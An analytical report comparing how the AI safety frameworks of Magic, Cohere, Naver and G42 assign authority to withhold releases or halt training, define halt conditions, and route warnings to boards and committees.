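# Decision authority and external review in the safety frameworks of Magic, Cohere, Naver and G42

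## The four companies, their safety documents and the parts of a working check

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will assess its most capable models for serious risks and what it will do about those risks. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and by late 2025 its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had published a framework. These documents are largely a company's promises about its own conduct, so their force depends on who inside the company may withhold a model or stop its training, what that person is told, and who can overrule the decision.

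Four of the twelve safety frameworks come from Magic, Cohere, Naver and G42, which attract far less scrutiny than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. At first sight, Magic fits the description of a small, founder-controlled company fairly well, but Naver, a listed corporation, and G42, a state-linked group, do not.

### The Seoul commitments

All four companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that the British and South Korean governments announced. Sixteen companies agreed to it on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's original list includes Cohere, G42 and Naver. Magic signed later, as MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025. Each original signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

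The text has eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. Companies promise to assess their models "across the AI lifecycle", including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. Under Paragraph IV, if a model reaches a threshold, the company will develop and deploy it further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold, and in the extreme it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This commitment covers training as well as release. It leaves the judgement to the company, since the test is whether "they assess" the risk to be low enough.

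The commitments contain little detail on internal accountability. Paragraph VI asks signatories to keep governance frameworks under review and to provide for "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". It does not specify which roles, or whether the person who decides on a launch should be someone other than the person who wants it. A company could arguably comply by assigning every responsibility to its chief executive.

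The wording on outside involvement is weaker still. Under paragraph VIII, companies must explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company can comply by saying that none of them take part. Paragraph VII adds that companies should share details too sensitive for publication with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

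Another loophole, perhaps the largest for these four companies, is that the commitments apply only to frontier AI. The text defines this as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, a developer that trails the leaders has promised nothing about its current models. The four companies published frameworks anyway, so they evidently did not rely on that reading in 2025, but they could still do so.

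### The companies and their documents

| Company | Head office | Document | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | San Francisco | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024 |
| Naver | Seongnam, South Korea | AI Safety Framework | 17 June 2024; version 2.0 on 7 July 2026 |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Cohere | Toronto | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |

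**Magic**, founded in 2022, builds models that write software and that it hopes will automate research. Built In's recruitment page, *Magic (magic.dev)*, lists 47 staff, while another job site lists 80. *Magic*, a profile by CapitalG, one of its investors, describes the company as a public benefit corporation (an American company form with a stated public purpose alongside profit) that aims to build "aligned, superhuman AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

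Magic is still training large models, so its rule about stopping remains relevant. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), an update of 8 September, reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the computation and at a cost of about $0.5 million. It also reports that the company then scaled up tenfold, for about $4 million, and beat every publicly available open base model on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Predicting text well does not make a model dangerous, but a company with perhaps fifty employees is now training models good enough for its 2024 policy to matter, and it says it is scaling towards trillion-parameter ones.

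**Cohere** sells language models to businesses and governments, often to run on the customer's own machines. On 16 September 2026, Cohere announced that it had signed an agreement to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha, subject to regulatory approval. The combined company would have more than 1,000 employees and twin headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The deal is reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*).

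When Cohere (2025) launched its framework, it called the document a first version and promised updates. Version 1.0 still appears to be current. Cohere concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", such as discriminatory outputs, insecure code and data breaches, whereas most other developers set thresholds for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Cohere argued that research on catastrophic risks was immature. It said that studies of biological risk, for instance, looked at access to information without following the whole chain from information to weapon, and did not systematically compare language models with the internet. That was a fair criticism of much of the literature in early 2025. However, the framework still lacks the severe-risk thresholds called for in the Seoul commitments, and Cohere's argument needs to be revisited as new evidence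 arrives.

**Naver** runs South Korea's best-known search engine and other online services, and trains its own HyperCLOVA X models. PR Newswire's *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA to Expand Korea's National AI Factory* (2026) describes a plan to expand an AI installation at Naver's Sejong data centre from an initial 55 megawatts to 200.

Naver's original framework (NAVER, 2024) addressed two dangers: loss of control, meaning AI systems that severely disempower humanity, and misuse, for example to develop biochemical weapons. It included a grid of instructions for misuse. If a general-purpose system had a high need for safeguards, the company would add them before deploying it, but for a special-purpose system with the same need, the entry reads "Do not deploy AI systems". NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) shifts the focus from models to the services built on them, as Lee (2026)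 reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*. The riskiest services get an impact assessment before launch and further evaluation afterwards. Version 2.0 no longer includes the loss-of-control category or the instruction not to deploy.

It is unclear whether Naver's 2024 rules, including the one on dangerous models, still apply. Naver now calls the 2024 text a "Beta", which suggests that the new version replaces it. But Naver has also reissued that text under the name of its AI Safety Center, which it created only in March 2026.

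**G42** is a technology group that builds data centres and AI models, including the Arabic-English Jais family. In May 2025 it joined OpenAI and several other American companies in announcing Stargate UAE, a very large computing campus in Abu Dhabi. G42's approach to severe risk is by far the most conventional of the four. It developed its framework with METR and SaferAI, a French nonprofit, and set capability thresholds for biological threats and offensive cyber operations. The framework also has two sets of safeguards, each with four levels. One set limits misuse of a deployed model, and the other protects the model from theft. G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases, the last beginning after twelve months, so all of it should be in operation by late 2026. The company also promised annual transparency reports.

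### What makes a rule a check

A written rule restrains a company only if several other things are in place. The company needs a halt condition, meaning a stated circumstance in which it will not release a model or will pause the model's development. Information about that circumstance must reach the person or body that decides. The decision-maker needs a decision right, meaning the stated power to approve, withhold or stop, and enough independence from the people who want to ship the product to use that power. Someone else must verify that the company followed the rule, and ignoring it must have a consequence.

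Banks have long experience with this. Suppose a bank forbids any trading desk to hold positions that could lose more than $50 million in a day. Each evening, staff who do not work for the desk calculate its exposure and send the figure to the chief risk officer, who can order the desk to sell. The head of trading cannot dismiss the officer or set the officer's bonus. Auditors later compare the reported figures with the actual trades, and the bank fires any trader who ignored an order to sell. If the desk calculates its own exposure instead, a trader can hide a bad position until the auditors arrive, even though the limit, the officer and the auditors are all still there. By then, the bank may have lost the money.

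AI developers have a harder version of the problem, starting with the halt condition, because dangerous capabilities have no agreed unit of measurement, whereas possible financial losses can be measured in dollars. METR (2025) looks in each framework for a commitment to stop deployment if worrying capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. Under Cohere's "bright line", the company instead considers a model fit to launch when tests show no significant regressions from the versions it has already launched. This sets no ceiling on capability, so a much more capable model could pass if it did no worse on the existing safety tests.

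Information is also hard to get, because someone has to choose tests, run them and try hard to draw out the model's abilities, and the people best equipped to do this are often the ones who built the model. Independence is scarce for the same reason, particularly in a company of 47 people, where almost everyone has a stake in the product. The documents name decision-makers (Cohere's chief executive delegates the release decision to the chief scientist, and Naver's board of directors has the final say), but this alone does not show how free they are to refuse.

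Verification means little without details of how it will be done. One paper on the Seoul commitments, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), lists among the things to disclose which internal teams and outside bodies will test a model, what resources they have, and how many weeks they will get. The time allowed matters because an evaluator with full access may find less in three days than one with modest access would find in two months.

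The Seoul text sets no penalties for signatories that break their commitments. It requires a signatory that changes its approach to give the public an update with reasons. A signatory that breaks its word may face embarrassment, but any firmer consequence has to come from company law, regulators, customers or investors.

### Withholding a release and stopping training

"Pausing" a model involves at least two decisions, one about training and one about release, though people often speak of it as one. Training usually takes weeks or months, during which a developer runs enormous numbers of calculations to adjust the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour. The result is a set of files. Release comes afterwards, when the company gives customers access to the model or publishes the files.

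Developers save copies of a model during training, before any release, and each copy is a working model of a sort. A thief with sufficient hardware can run a stolen copy without the company's safeguards or monitoring. Employees can use an unreleased model on the company's own code and research, where its mistakes or misbehaviour could do damage that no customer sees. Withholding release prevents neither theft nor internal use. Stopping the training run keeps the company from making a more capable model, though the existing copies remain.

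The companies recognise the risk that unreleased models could be stolen. The Seoul commitments call for strong security for "unreleased model weights", and G42 has a separate, graded set of protections against theft. Cohere lists model theft among the risks of the training stage and restricts access to unreleased weights more tightly than access to other systems. Internal use gets less attention, though METR (2025) has a separate heading for it, "Internal use risk reports", in an example framework. Internal use matters a good deal for Magic, which wants to automate research and so has good reason to try its models on its own work first.

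The power to block a release and the power to stop a training run also differ in what happens when nobody acts. A release normally needs someone's approval, so a cautious decision-maker can hold a model back by not approving it. A training run, once started, continues until it finishes or someone intervenes. Stopping it requires test results from a half-trained model, the authority to leave expensive chips idle, and enough time to use both.

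Time may be the tightest of these. Naver's 2024 framework set a goal of evaluating its most capable systems every three months. Magic's larger run cost about $4 million, which would buy a million chip-hours at an assumed price of $4 each. A cluster of 1,000 chips would use those up in six weeks, so a run like that could start and finish between two quarterly reviews. Naver partly anticipated this problem by calling for an earlier evaluation whenever performance rose sixfold, with computing power as a possible measure. A tenfold increase like Magic's would have triggered that evaluation.

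Withholding a release is still the more valuable power in some cases. For example, many of Cohere's customers run its models on their own premises, where Cohere has no access to their data or computing environment. Once such a customer has the model, Cohere cannot monitor how people use it and may be unable to take it back.

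## Who can withhold a model or stop its training

Cohere gives one officer the final say over releases. Naver gives it to the board of directors, and G42 divides it among several committees. Magic has the most specific rule of the four about stopping development, but it does not name who would give the order.

A company needs to name a decision-maker and clearly define when that person should withhold a model or stop its training. Of the four companies, Cohere has the clearest decision-maker but one of the weakest definitions of when to halt.

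### Cohere

Cohere's chief executive delegates to the chief scientist the final authority to decide whether a product is safe, secure and ready for customers. The chief scientist decides after modelling staff run a last round of evaluations as a model nears launch. This arrangement is simple, so everyone at the company can know whose approval a launch needs.

The authority covers only what Cohere makes available to customers, so it excludes unreleased models used by Cohere's own staff. Cohere also has no rule that requires it to stop a training run, and nobody is assigned to stop one. It does test models throughout development and adjusts algorithms and training data in response, so a bad result would probably change how the work continues.

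Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their go/no-go protocols, the rules for deciding whether a model may proceed. Cohere and xAI scored 10%. The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Still, Cohere's low score looks fair, given the test its chief scientist has to apply.

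That test is the "bright line" of no significant regressions from earlier versions. Suppose that Cohere gives each new model 500 requests for malware, and its current model complies with 100. If the next model also complies with 100, it passes. Even if 100 was far too many to begin with, the test would not show it, because the standard is whatever risk the company accepted last time.

Risk can also creep upwards. Cohere does not define "significant", but a common approach is to ask whether a difference is larger than chance would easily explain. Suppose that Cohere uses the conventional 5% level of statistical significance and compares each release with the one before it. The following results, which are invented, would all pass:

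| Release | Harmful answers to 500 requests | Significant rise since the previous release? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (4%) | – |
| B | 30 (6%) | No |
| C | 40 (8%) | No |
| D | 50 (10%) | No |

Release D gives harmful answers two and a half times as often as release A, and a direct comparison would show a clearly significant rise. Cohere might make that comparison, since its wording refers to previous "versions" in the plural, but it does not say how far back it looks. Testing with more requests would also help distinguish smaller changes from chance.

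A more serious problem arises when the model becomes more capable. Suppose the old and new models both comply with 20 of the 500 malware requests, but the old model's code works in one case and the new model's code works in 12. The rate of harmful answers is still 4%, but the rate of working malware has risen from 0.2% to 2.4%. A test that counts only whether the model complied would miss this twelvefold increase.

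Some abilities have no earlier score to compare with. If a new model can operate a web browser and send emails, and its predecessor could only write text, Cohere has no baseline for how often the model sends something it shouldn't. Cohere lists "excessive agency" among the risks of deployment. It could write new tests and judge the results without a baseline, but the bright line does not specify what result would be bad enough for the chief scientist to refuse a launch.

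Cohere's bright line may even count against some safety improvements. The final evaluation covers performance as well as safety, and one of Cohere's stated goals is to reduce "over-refusal", where a model declines harmless requests. A new safeguard that blocked more malware but made the model less helpful could therefore count as a regression. Cohere doesn't explain how the chief scientist should weigh safety against performance.

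Regression testing is still worthwhile. Software companies use it routinely because changes often break things that used to work, and further training can easily weaken a model's safeguards. Cohere also adds to its tests over time. In one exercise, it changed the wording of safety instructions to find where a model stopped following them, then turned the results into an evaluation for later versions. Comparing a model with its predecessor is informative for insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which are among Cohere's main concerns. It is much worse at detecting new dangers from greater capability, which are the main reason safety frameworks exist.

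Cohere's customers may also run their own tests before they launch a product built on a Cohere model. A bank that dislikes the results can decline to use the model, which protects the bank but leaves the model available to everyone else.

### Naver

On paper, Naver gives the decision to a more powerful body than the other three companies do. Its 2024 framework assigned final decisions to the board of directors or the board's risk management committee, and version 2.0 keeps this arrangement. Stelling and colleagues gave the 2024 version 90% on board-level risk oversight for this reason, tying it with OpenAI for the highest mark.

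Naver has not said that a launch needs the board's approval. Under the 2024 framework, the board decided on the issues that a working group chose to raise with it. If nobody raised a problem, the service could presumably launch without the board considering it. At Cohere, by contrast, a launch needs the chief scientist's approval.

Naver's two documents differ much more in what they tell the decision-maker to do:

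| | 2024 framework | Version 2.0 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Object of assessment | AI systems | AI services |
| Highest risk | Do not deploy | Assess impact before launch and keep evaluating safety afterwards |
| Intermediate risk | Withhold deployment until additional safety measures are in place, or open the system only to authorised users | Establish safety measures suited to the service in advance |
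| Lowest risk | Deploy and monitor | Establish safety measures, then respond to problems after launch |
| Loss of control | Evaluate every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | No separate provision |
| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board or its risk management committee |

The 2024 prohibition was narrower than it looks because it applied only to systems with both a special purpose and a high need for safeguards. Naver's example of a special purpose was biochemical weaponisation, and a search company was unlikely to launch a product for that. Naver introduced the prohibition with the words "In theory, there may be cases", which suggests that it didn't expect to apply the rule.

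The instruction to withhold deployment mattered more in practice, because it applied to general-purpose systems such as chatbots. If Naver found that one could help people make weapons, it had to restrict that ability and reduce the risk sufficiently before launch. Naver would judge what was sufficient, but it had at least committed to delaying the launch until then.

Naver said it hoped to evaluate its systems for loss of control every three months, but did not say what finding would lead it to stop training one. It is also unclear whether this schedule covered Naver's own models. The framework divided AI into "hyperscale", "frontier" and "future" systems, and only frontier systems had a three-month cycle. Hyperscale systems had no set cycle, and the copy of the framework that Naver now publishes describes the company's own language model as hyperscale.

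Version 2.0 replaces most of these instructions with procedures. Its strictest category covers services with a high impact in a "special domain", which means a field where South Korea's AI Basic Act recognises high-impact AI, such as health care or hiring. Naver will carry out an impact assessment before launching one. It says that it uses its safety evaluations to "determine whether the service meets our safety standards", but it doesn't set out the standards or say what happens to a service that fails. If the assessment found a serious risk of physical harm, Naver would presumably delay the launch, and its board might well insist on it, but outsiders can no longer point to a written rule that requires Naver to wait, as they could in 2024.

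Naver has a reasonable case for looking at services. The same model may be harmless when it recommends shoes and dangerous when it advises patients. Naver also now combines its own models with models from other companies, whose training it has no power to stop. Evaluating each model alone could miss risks that come from how the parts of a service interact. But Naver still develops its own models, and version 2.0 applies to the teams that do so. The company could have added rules for services while keeping the rules for models.

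Naver does not say whether the 2024 framework still applies. In version 2.0, it says it has "continuously refined" the earlier framework and reclassified its misuse risks as risks that may arise within services. This suggests that version 2.0 replaces the 2024 framework, but the reissued copy of the 2024 text has no notice that it is out of date.

Version 2.0 is most likely the operating document now, with the older one kept online for reference. If both were in force, Naver would need to say which takes precedence, because they conflict in some cases. A special-purpose service with a high need for safeguards falls under "Do not deploy" in the older document, but version 2.0 allows Naver to launch it after an assessment. Naver's board therefore probably now has the final say, with no written rule on when it must refuse a launch. Neither document requires the board to stop a training run under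 any circumstances.

### G42

G42 has conventional conditions for halting both release and training. Its February 2025 framework, which METR quotes, matches more capable models with stronger safeguards. Deployment "must be restricted" if G42 cannot achieve the necessary safeguards against misuse, and "further capabilities development of the model must be paused" if it cannot achieve the necessary protection against theft. Separate conditions make sense because restricting a model's release does not prevent its theft.

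G42 has four levels of deployment safeguards. At level 3, a model should withstand sophisticated attempts to get around its restrictions, and at level 4 it should withstand attempts backed by a state programme. For security, G42 lists access controls and simulated attacks at level 2, and encryption and multi-party access controls at level 3. A model needs stronger safeguards when it reaches one of G42's capability thresholds, one of which concerns helping someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. G42 presumes that a model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitively below it.

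Suppose G42 trains a model that needs level 3 on both scales. G42's filters and monitoring meet level 3, but its protection against theft reaches only level 2. G42 would have to pause further capabilities development, but the rule, read literally, would not stop it from selling the model as it stands. If the filters and monitoring were at level 2 and the protection against theft at level 3, G42 would have to restrict deployment but could continue training.

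The wording is also open to argument. Restricting deployment could mean cancelling a release or only offering the model to a smaller group of customers. The duty begins when G42 "cannot" achieve a level of protection, which isn't quite the same as not having achieved it yet. A team that expects to fix its security in three months could say the level is achievable and keep training in the meantime. A tighter rule would require a pause from when the model needs the protection until that protection is in place.

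The rule also doesn't specify who restricts deployment or who pauses development. In February 2025, the obvious candidate was the Frontier AI Governance Board, whose four members G42 named when it announced the framework: Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer; Alexander Trafton, the head of technology risk; Martin Edelman, the general counsel; and Adele O'Herlihy, the head of responsible AI. The board's duties included overseeing frontier model operations, reviewing the most capable models for compliance and investigating possible breaches. It was to refer serious breaches to the G42 Executive Leadership Committee. G42 didn't explicitly list the power to block a release or stop a training run, but it said that the list of duties was not exhaustive.

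Stelling and colleagues nevertheless gave G42 90% for having a dedicated risk committee, when most of the other companies got zero, and 75% for its go/no-go protocol. Overall, G42 came second on governance with 38%, behind Anthropic's 49%. The researchers did this work at SaferAI, which had helped G42 develop the framework. They published their reasoning for each score, which makes favouritism easier to check for, but the high marks still warrant some caution. The 75% in particular seems generous for a protocol that doesn't identify who applies it.

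G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the more elaborate structure that G42 had set out by October 2025. "RAI" in the names of its bodies stands for "responsible AI".

| Body | Stated power |
|---|---|
| RAI Executive Council | Sets strategy, gives final approval to policies and oversees the RAI Team |
| Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee | Evaluates and approves frontier, sensitive and high-risk uses before deployment |
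| RAI Review Committee | Evaluates and approves AI products and systems, and can halt projects "in extreme cases" |
| RAI Team | Signs off on projects and gives them the green light |

The frontier committee seems to have replaced the Governance Board. G42 makes it responsible for model compliance, safety protocols and incident response, the same duties it gave the Board in February. But G42 does not explain the change, and it uses three slightly different names for the committee in the same report. It also does not name the committee's members, so an outsider can't tell whether the four officers still serve.

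A new frontier model would go through roughly these steps. Before development starts, the project team prepares a risk assessment, which goes to the Review Committee and then to the frontier committee. If either committee finds the risk too high, the project team must work with the RAI Team to reduce it. If they can't, the project does not proceed. After development, the project team prepares another assessment, and the relevant committee must make sure the team has dealt with the risks before launch. The RAI Team is responsible for the final sign-off.

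The first of these reviews is valuable and fairly unusual. A company that refuses a project at the planning stage doesn't need to interrupt an expensive training run later, and it never creates weights that someone could steal. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the committee has to rely on forecasts. Developers often can't predict which abilities will emerge during training, and a project that looked acceptable at the start may look very different after two months.

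It is less clear who could stop a run that has already begun. Only the Review Committee has explicit power to halt a project, but G42 refers frontier models to the other committee, whose listed powers don't include halting one. The Review Committee may keep its power over projects it has referred. If it doesn't, neither committee has explicit power to halt the riskiest models. The phrase "in extreme cases" is also hard to reconcile with the February framework, which G42 still lists among its policies and under which a security shortfall is enough to require a pause. A committee member who wanted to avoid a costly interruption could argue that a missing layer of encryption was not an extreme case.

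A launch at G42 apparently needs approval from both the committees and the RAI Team, so any of them could block it. The RAI Team can presumably refuse to sign off after the committees have approved, since its sign-off would otherwise be a formality. It probably can't approve a launch that a committee has rejected, because teams may proceed only after "satisfactory completion" of the assessment. However, G42 also says that the committees "inform the Team of their assessments", which suggests a more advisory role. The published account allows either interpretation.

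G42 does not describe any way to bring an individual model before the Executive Council, which would be the natural place to settle such a disagreement. G42 calls the Council the highest-level oversight body, and the RAI Team works under its supervision, but its stated functions are about strategy, policy and staffing. In October 2025, G42 said the Council had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", so it may not yet have begun its work.

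The Council derives its authority from the group chief executive, who therefore probably has the last word at G42 if the committees and the RAI Team disagree, though G42 has not said so. G42 has published more about its committees than the other three companies have about theirs, but it has not published a rule for settling such disagreements. Stelling and colleagues found that companies across most of the industry also leave it unclear who holds the final decision or a veto.

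### Magic

Magic's main halt condition is a lack of adequate tests for dangerous capabilities. METR quotes Magic's threshold for requiring these tests as a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, at the end of a training run. Magic also uses private benchmarks. Once a model passes the threshold, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops models much further or releases such a model to the public. If adequate tests are not ready by then, Magic says "we will halt further model development" until they are.

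For example, suppose a training run ends on 1 March, the model scores 55%, and Magic has tests for cyberattacks but none for biological weapons, one of the four dangers it has said it may need to test for. Magic should then stop development. It can resume if the missing tests are ready on 1 May and the results are acceptable.

An important strength of Magic's rule is that it gives engineers who want to continue training a strong reason to finish the company's tests, because training must stop until the tests are ready. Most halt conditions require a company to stop if it discovers something dangerous, which gives it a reason not to look very hard.

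They also have an interest in calling mediocre tests adequate. Magic promises to develop its tests with input from relevant experts but doesn't say who decides whether the tests are good enough. A few dozen multiple-choice questions about viruses could arguably count as a test for biological risk, and so could a trial in which people attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help, but the questions would be much quicker to prepare.

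Another limitation is that Magic checks the score at the end of a run, so the rule can stop the next stage of development but not the run that produced the dangerous model. If the previous model scored 40% and a much larger one scores 80%, Magic will have passed the threshold by a wide margin before anyone has to act. This matters because Magic has recently increased the scale of its training tenfold. Checking saved copies of the model halfway through a run would give more warning.

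Once Magic's tests are ready, if they show that the risk in any area it monitors has passed a "red line", the company will adopt safety measures. In the worst case, it will delay or pause development until it has brought the dangerous capability under control. It might first try training the model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its outputs, and pause only if it judged these measures too weak.

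None of these rules specifies who would order the halt. Magic writes "we will halt", but "we" could refer to at least three groups. The engineering team runs the coding benchmarks and must immediately tell the leadership team and the board of directors if a model passes the threshold. Magic does not give the engineers the power to stop work, nor does it say that the leadership team or the board must act on the report.

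In practice, the chief executive would probably give the order, since they can direct the staff and decide how the company uses its computers. The board could presumably also give it under its general powers. Problems would arise if the two disagreed, or if each assumed the other was handling it. Suppose engineers report a score of 55% a few hours before the next run is due to start automatically. The policy requires a halt, but if the run goes ahead, no one has clearly failed in their duty. Adding one sentence to the policy would fix most of this. For example, it could require the chief executive to suspend training within 24 hours of such a report and the board to approve its resumption.

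Stelling and colleagues scored Magic at 10% for governance overall, but it was among the ten companies that scored at least 50% for go/no-go protocols. These scores seem about right, since Magic has thought carefully about when to stop but much less about who would make that decision.

### The four companies compared

| Company | When it must withhold a release | When it must stop development | Who decides | Main uncertainty |
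|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Tests show a significant regression from earlier versions | No rule | Chief scientist, by delegation from the chief executive | What counts as significant, and what to do about new capabilities |
| Naver | 2024: safeguards are insufficient, or a special-purpose system is high-risk. Version 2.0: no stated result | No rule | Board of directors or its risk management committee | Whether the 2024 rules still apply |
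| G42 | It cannot achieve the necessary safeguards against misuse, or a committee finds the risks too high | It cannot achieve the necessary protection against theft, or a committee halts the project | Two committees and the RAI Team | Who prevails if they disagree |
| Magic | Tests find a dangerous capability and safeguards are not in place | Tests are not ready when a model passes the coding threshold, or in the worst case when a risk passes a red line | Not named | Who orders the halt |

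METR, the usual reference for comparisons like this, reaches a slightly different result. In December 2025, it counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development. It put Naver and G42 on the release list, Magic and G42 on the development list, and Cohere on neither. The four companies had the same results in METR's March 2025 count.

Leaving Magic off the release list is the most debatable of these judgements. Magic says that if its dangerous-capability tests trigger, safeguards "will be required in order to make our models available for wide use". METR quotes this sentence in its discussion of deployment safeguards. Requiring safeguards is, in effect, a promise to withhold a model that lacks them. METR may have wanted an explicit statement that Magic would stop a deployment, and "wide use" does leave room for a limited release.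 But METR counted G42's promise to restrict deployment, which leaves similar room.

Cohere's bright line is a condition for release, and a model that fails it should not launch. But METR was looking for commitments to stop if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready, and Cohere's test isn't designed to detect those capabilities. Leaving Cohere off the list therefore seems right, even though Cohere does have a rule for refusing a launch.

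The tally also doesn't distinguish strong promises from weak ones. The development list includes both Magic, which gives a numerical threshold, and NVIDIA, which refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without saying when a pause would be necessary. The tally can show which companies have addressed the subject, but not which of them would have to stop.

METR's tally is probably out of date for Naver. METR based it on Naver's 2024 framework, which ruled out deploying certain systems, and published it seven months before version 2.0. If the new version has replaced the old one, Naver no longer has a clear condition for halting release, and G42 would be the only one of the four still on METR's list of companies that do. Magic would also qualify under a more generous reading of its rule on wide use.

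## How warnings reach the decision-makers and who can waive the rules

A board of directors or a chief scientist can refuse to launch a dangerous model only after learning that it is dangerous. The staff who test the model usually find out first, so the decision depends heavily on what they report. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a simple model of how different people can hold the two.

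### Why the better-informed person often decides

In the model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of at least three projects, or none. They could be a board and its management, or a chief executive and a division head. The projects all look alike at first. The superior investigates, and with probability E she learns exactly what each project would bring to both of them. The subordinate does the same and succeeds with probability e. Each can improve their own odds by working harder, but the extra effort is a burden.

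If the superior is informed, she imposes her own choice. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends the option he prefers and she accepts it, because choosing without information could turn out much worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

Suppose the superior is informed with probability E = 0.1 and the subordinate with probability e = 0.9. The superior's choice prevails 10% of the time. The subordinate's choice prevails when he is informed and she is not, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, they choose no project. He therefore decides about eight times as often as she does, even though she always has the right to overrule him.

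This costs her little if they want the same things. Let B be her profit from her favourite project, and α the share of that profit she can expect from his favourite. Before counting the cost of her own effort, she expects:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

If B is $100 million and α is 0.9, she expects about $83 million. If α is only 0.2, she expects about $26 million.

Aghion and Tirole's model makes strong assumptions, including that people learn everything or nothing and, in the basic version, that the subordinate doesn't respond to bonuses. It also assumes that the superior never does worse with the subordinate's favourite project than with no project. This assumption matters most for AI safety, because an AI model that helps people build weapons could be far worse than no model. Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed superior has more power when a project could be worse than none,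 because she can refuse everything until the subordinate shows her verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful project.

That is a good argument for rules like Magic's, under which a lack of adequate tests is itself a reason to stop. Directors who know little about AI could enforce such a rule by asking to see the tests, though they would still need a way to tell good tests from bad ones.

The model also explains why a subordinate might withhold early information that would make his superior's investigation easier. If she is informed and chooses, he gets on average a share β of his best possible benefit. If she isn't, he gets the full benefit with probability e, the chance that he is informed himself. He therefore gains from helping her only if β is greater than e. With e = 0.9, he would have to expect her choice to give him more than 90% of his best possible benefit. A team that expects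 the board to cancel its launch would expect much less.

Superiors also learn less when they are busy or in a hurry. In extensions of the model, a superior with more subordinates investigates each one less, and a superior whose product will soon be obsolete investigates less before approving it. The first result may apply to Naver, whose directors also oversee a search engine and many other services. The second may apply to Magic, since a training run like its own may last only a few weeks.

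Companies can probably supervise safety reporting quite closely without making staff much less willing to investigate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate makes less effort if he expects to be overruled, but they limit this result to cases where nobody knows the right choice in advance. Where both sides already know what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money, more checking improves behaviour. Hiding a test score from the board is much closer to embezzlement than to an unusual research idea.

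### The routes for bad news

| Company | Who gathers warnings | Who receives them | When | Confidential channel for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Engineering team and a designated member of staff | Leadership team and board of directors | Immediately if a model passes the coding threshold; otherwise quarterly, to the board | None apparent |
| Naver | Service teams, AI Safety Center and risk management working group | Board of directors or its risk management committee | Not stated | None in version 2.0 |
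| G42 | Ambassadors in business units and the RAI Team | Review committees, senior leadership and RAI Executive Council | At two project reviews, and "regularly" | Anonymous hotline run by a third party |
| Cohere | Staff who run the final evaluations | Chief scientist | Before launch | None apparent |

Of the four companies, Magic gives warnings the most direct route to the board. Its engineers must report a score above the coding threshold to the board as well as to the leadership team, so the chief executive can't withhold the result from the board. Magic also promises to appoint someone to send the board a quarterly report on progress in implementing the policy and the models' current scores on the public and private benchmarks.

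The quarterly report gives directors some warning before a threshold is crossed. If it showed scores of 30%, 38% and 46% in successive quarters, they could ask whether the tests for dangerous capabilities would be ready by the time a model reached 50%. But if a training run started and ended between two reports, the board would have to rely on the engineers to notify it immediately.

Magic's list of contents for the report also omits security incidents, problems with unreleased models that staff already use, and disagreements about whether a test was good enough. The engineering team runs the benchmarks, "potentially in collaboration with external advisers", so the board may hear only from people who helped build the model.

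Under Naver's 2024 framework, by contrast, teams discussed possible risks at the company's Future AI Center, and the risk management working group chose which ones to raise with the board. This gave the working group a good deal of authority in practice, though some filtering is unavoidable because directors can't read every bug report.

The working group still exists under version 2.0 of Naver's framework, alongside the new AI Safety Center in the chief corporate responsibility officer's organisation. The Center works with service teams from planning until after launch, through a company-wide consultation process that tracks how all of Naver's services use AI. This should make it harder for a risky service to go unnoticed. Naver doesn't specify what the Center must report to the board, or how often. Users can report problems with a service, but the framework has no confidential channel for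 employees. Naver may well have a general one elsewhere, as large listed companies often do.

Of the four companies, G42 has the most ways to raise a concern. Each business unit has a "RAI Ambassador" who carries out risk assessments, looks out for problems and has a direct line to the RAI Team. G42 describes the ambassadors as an "early warning system". They are close to the work, so they should notice problems that a central office would miss. But the leaders of a business unit appoint its ambassador, so an ambassador who delays a launch may be holding up a project that belongs to those leaders.

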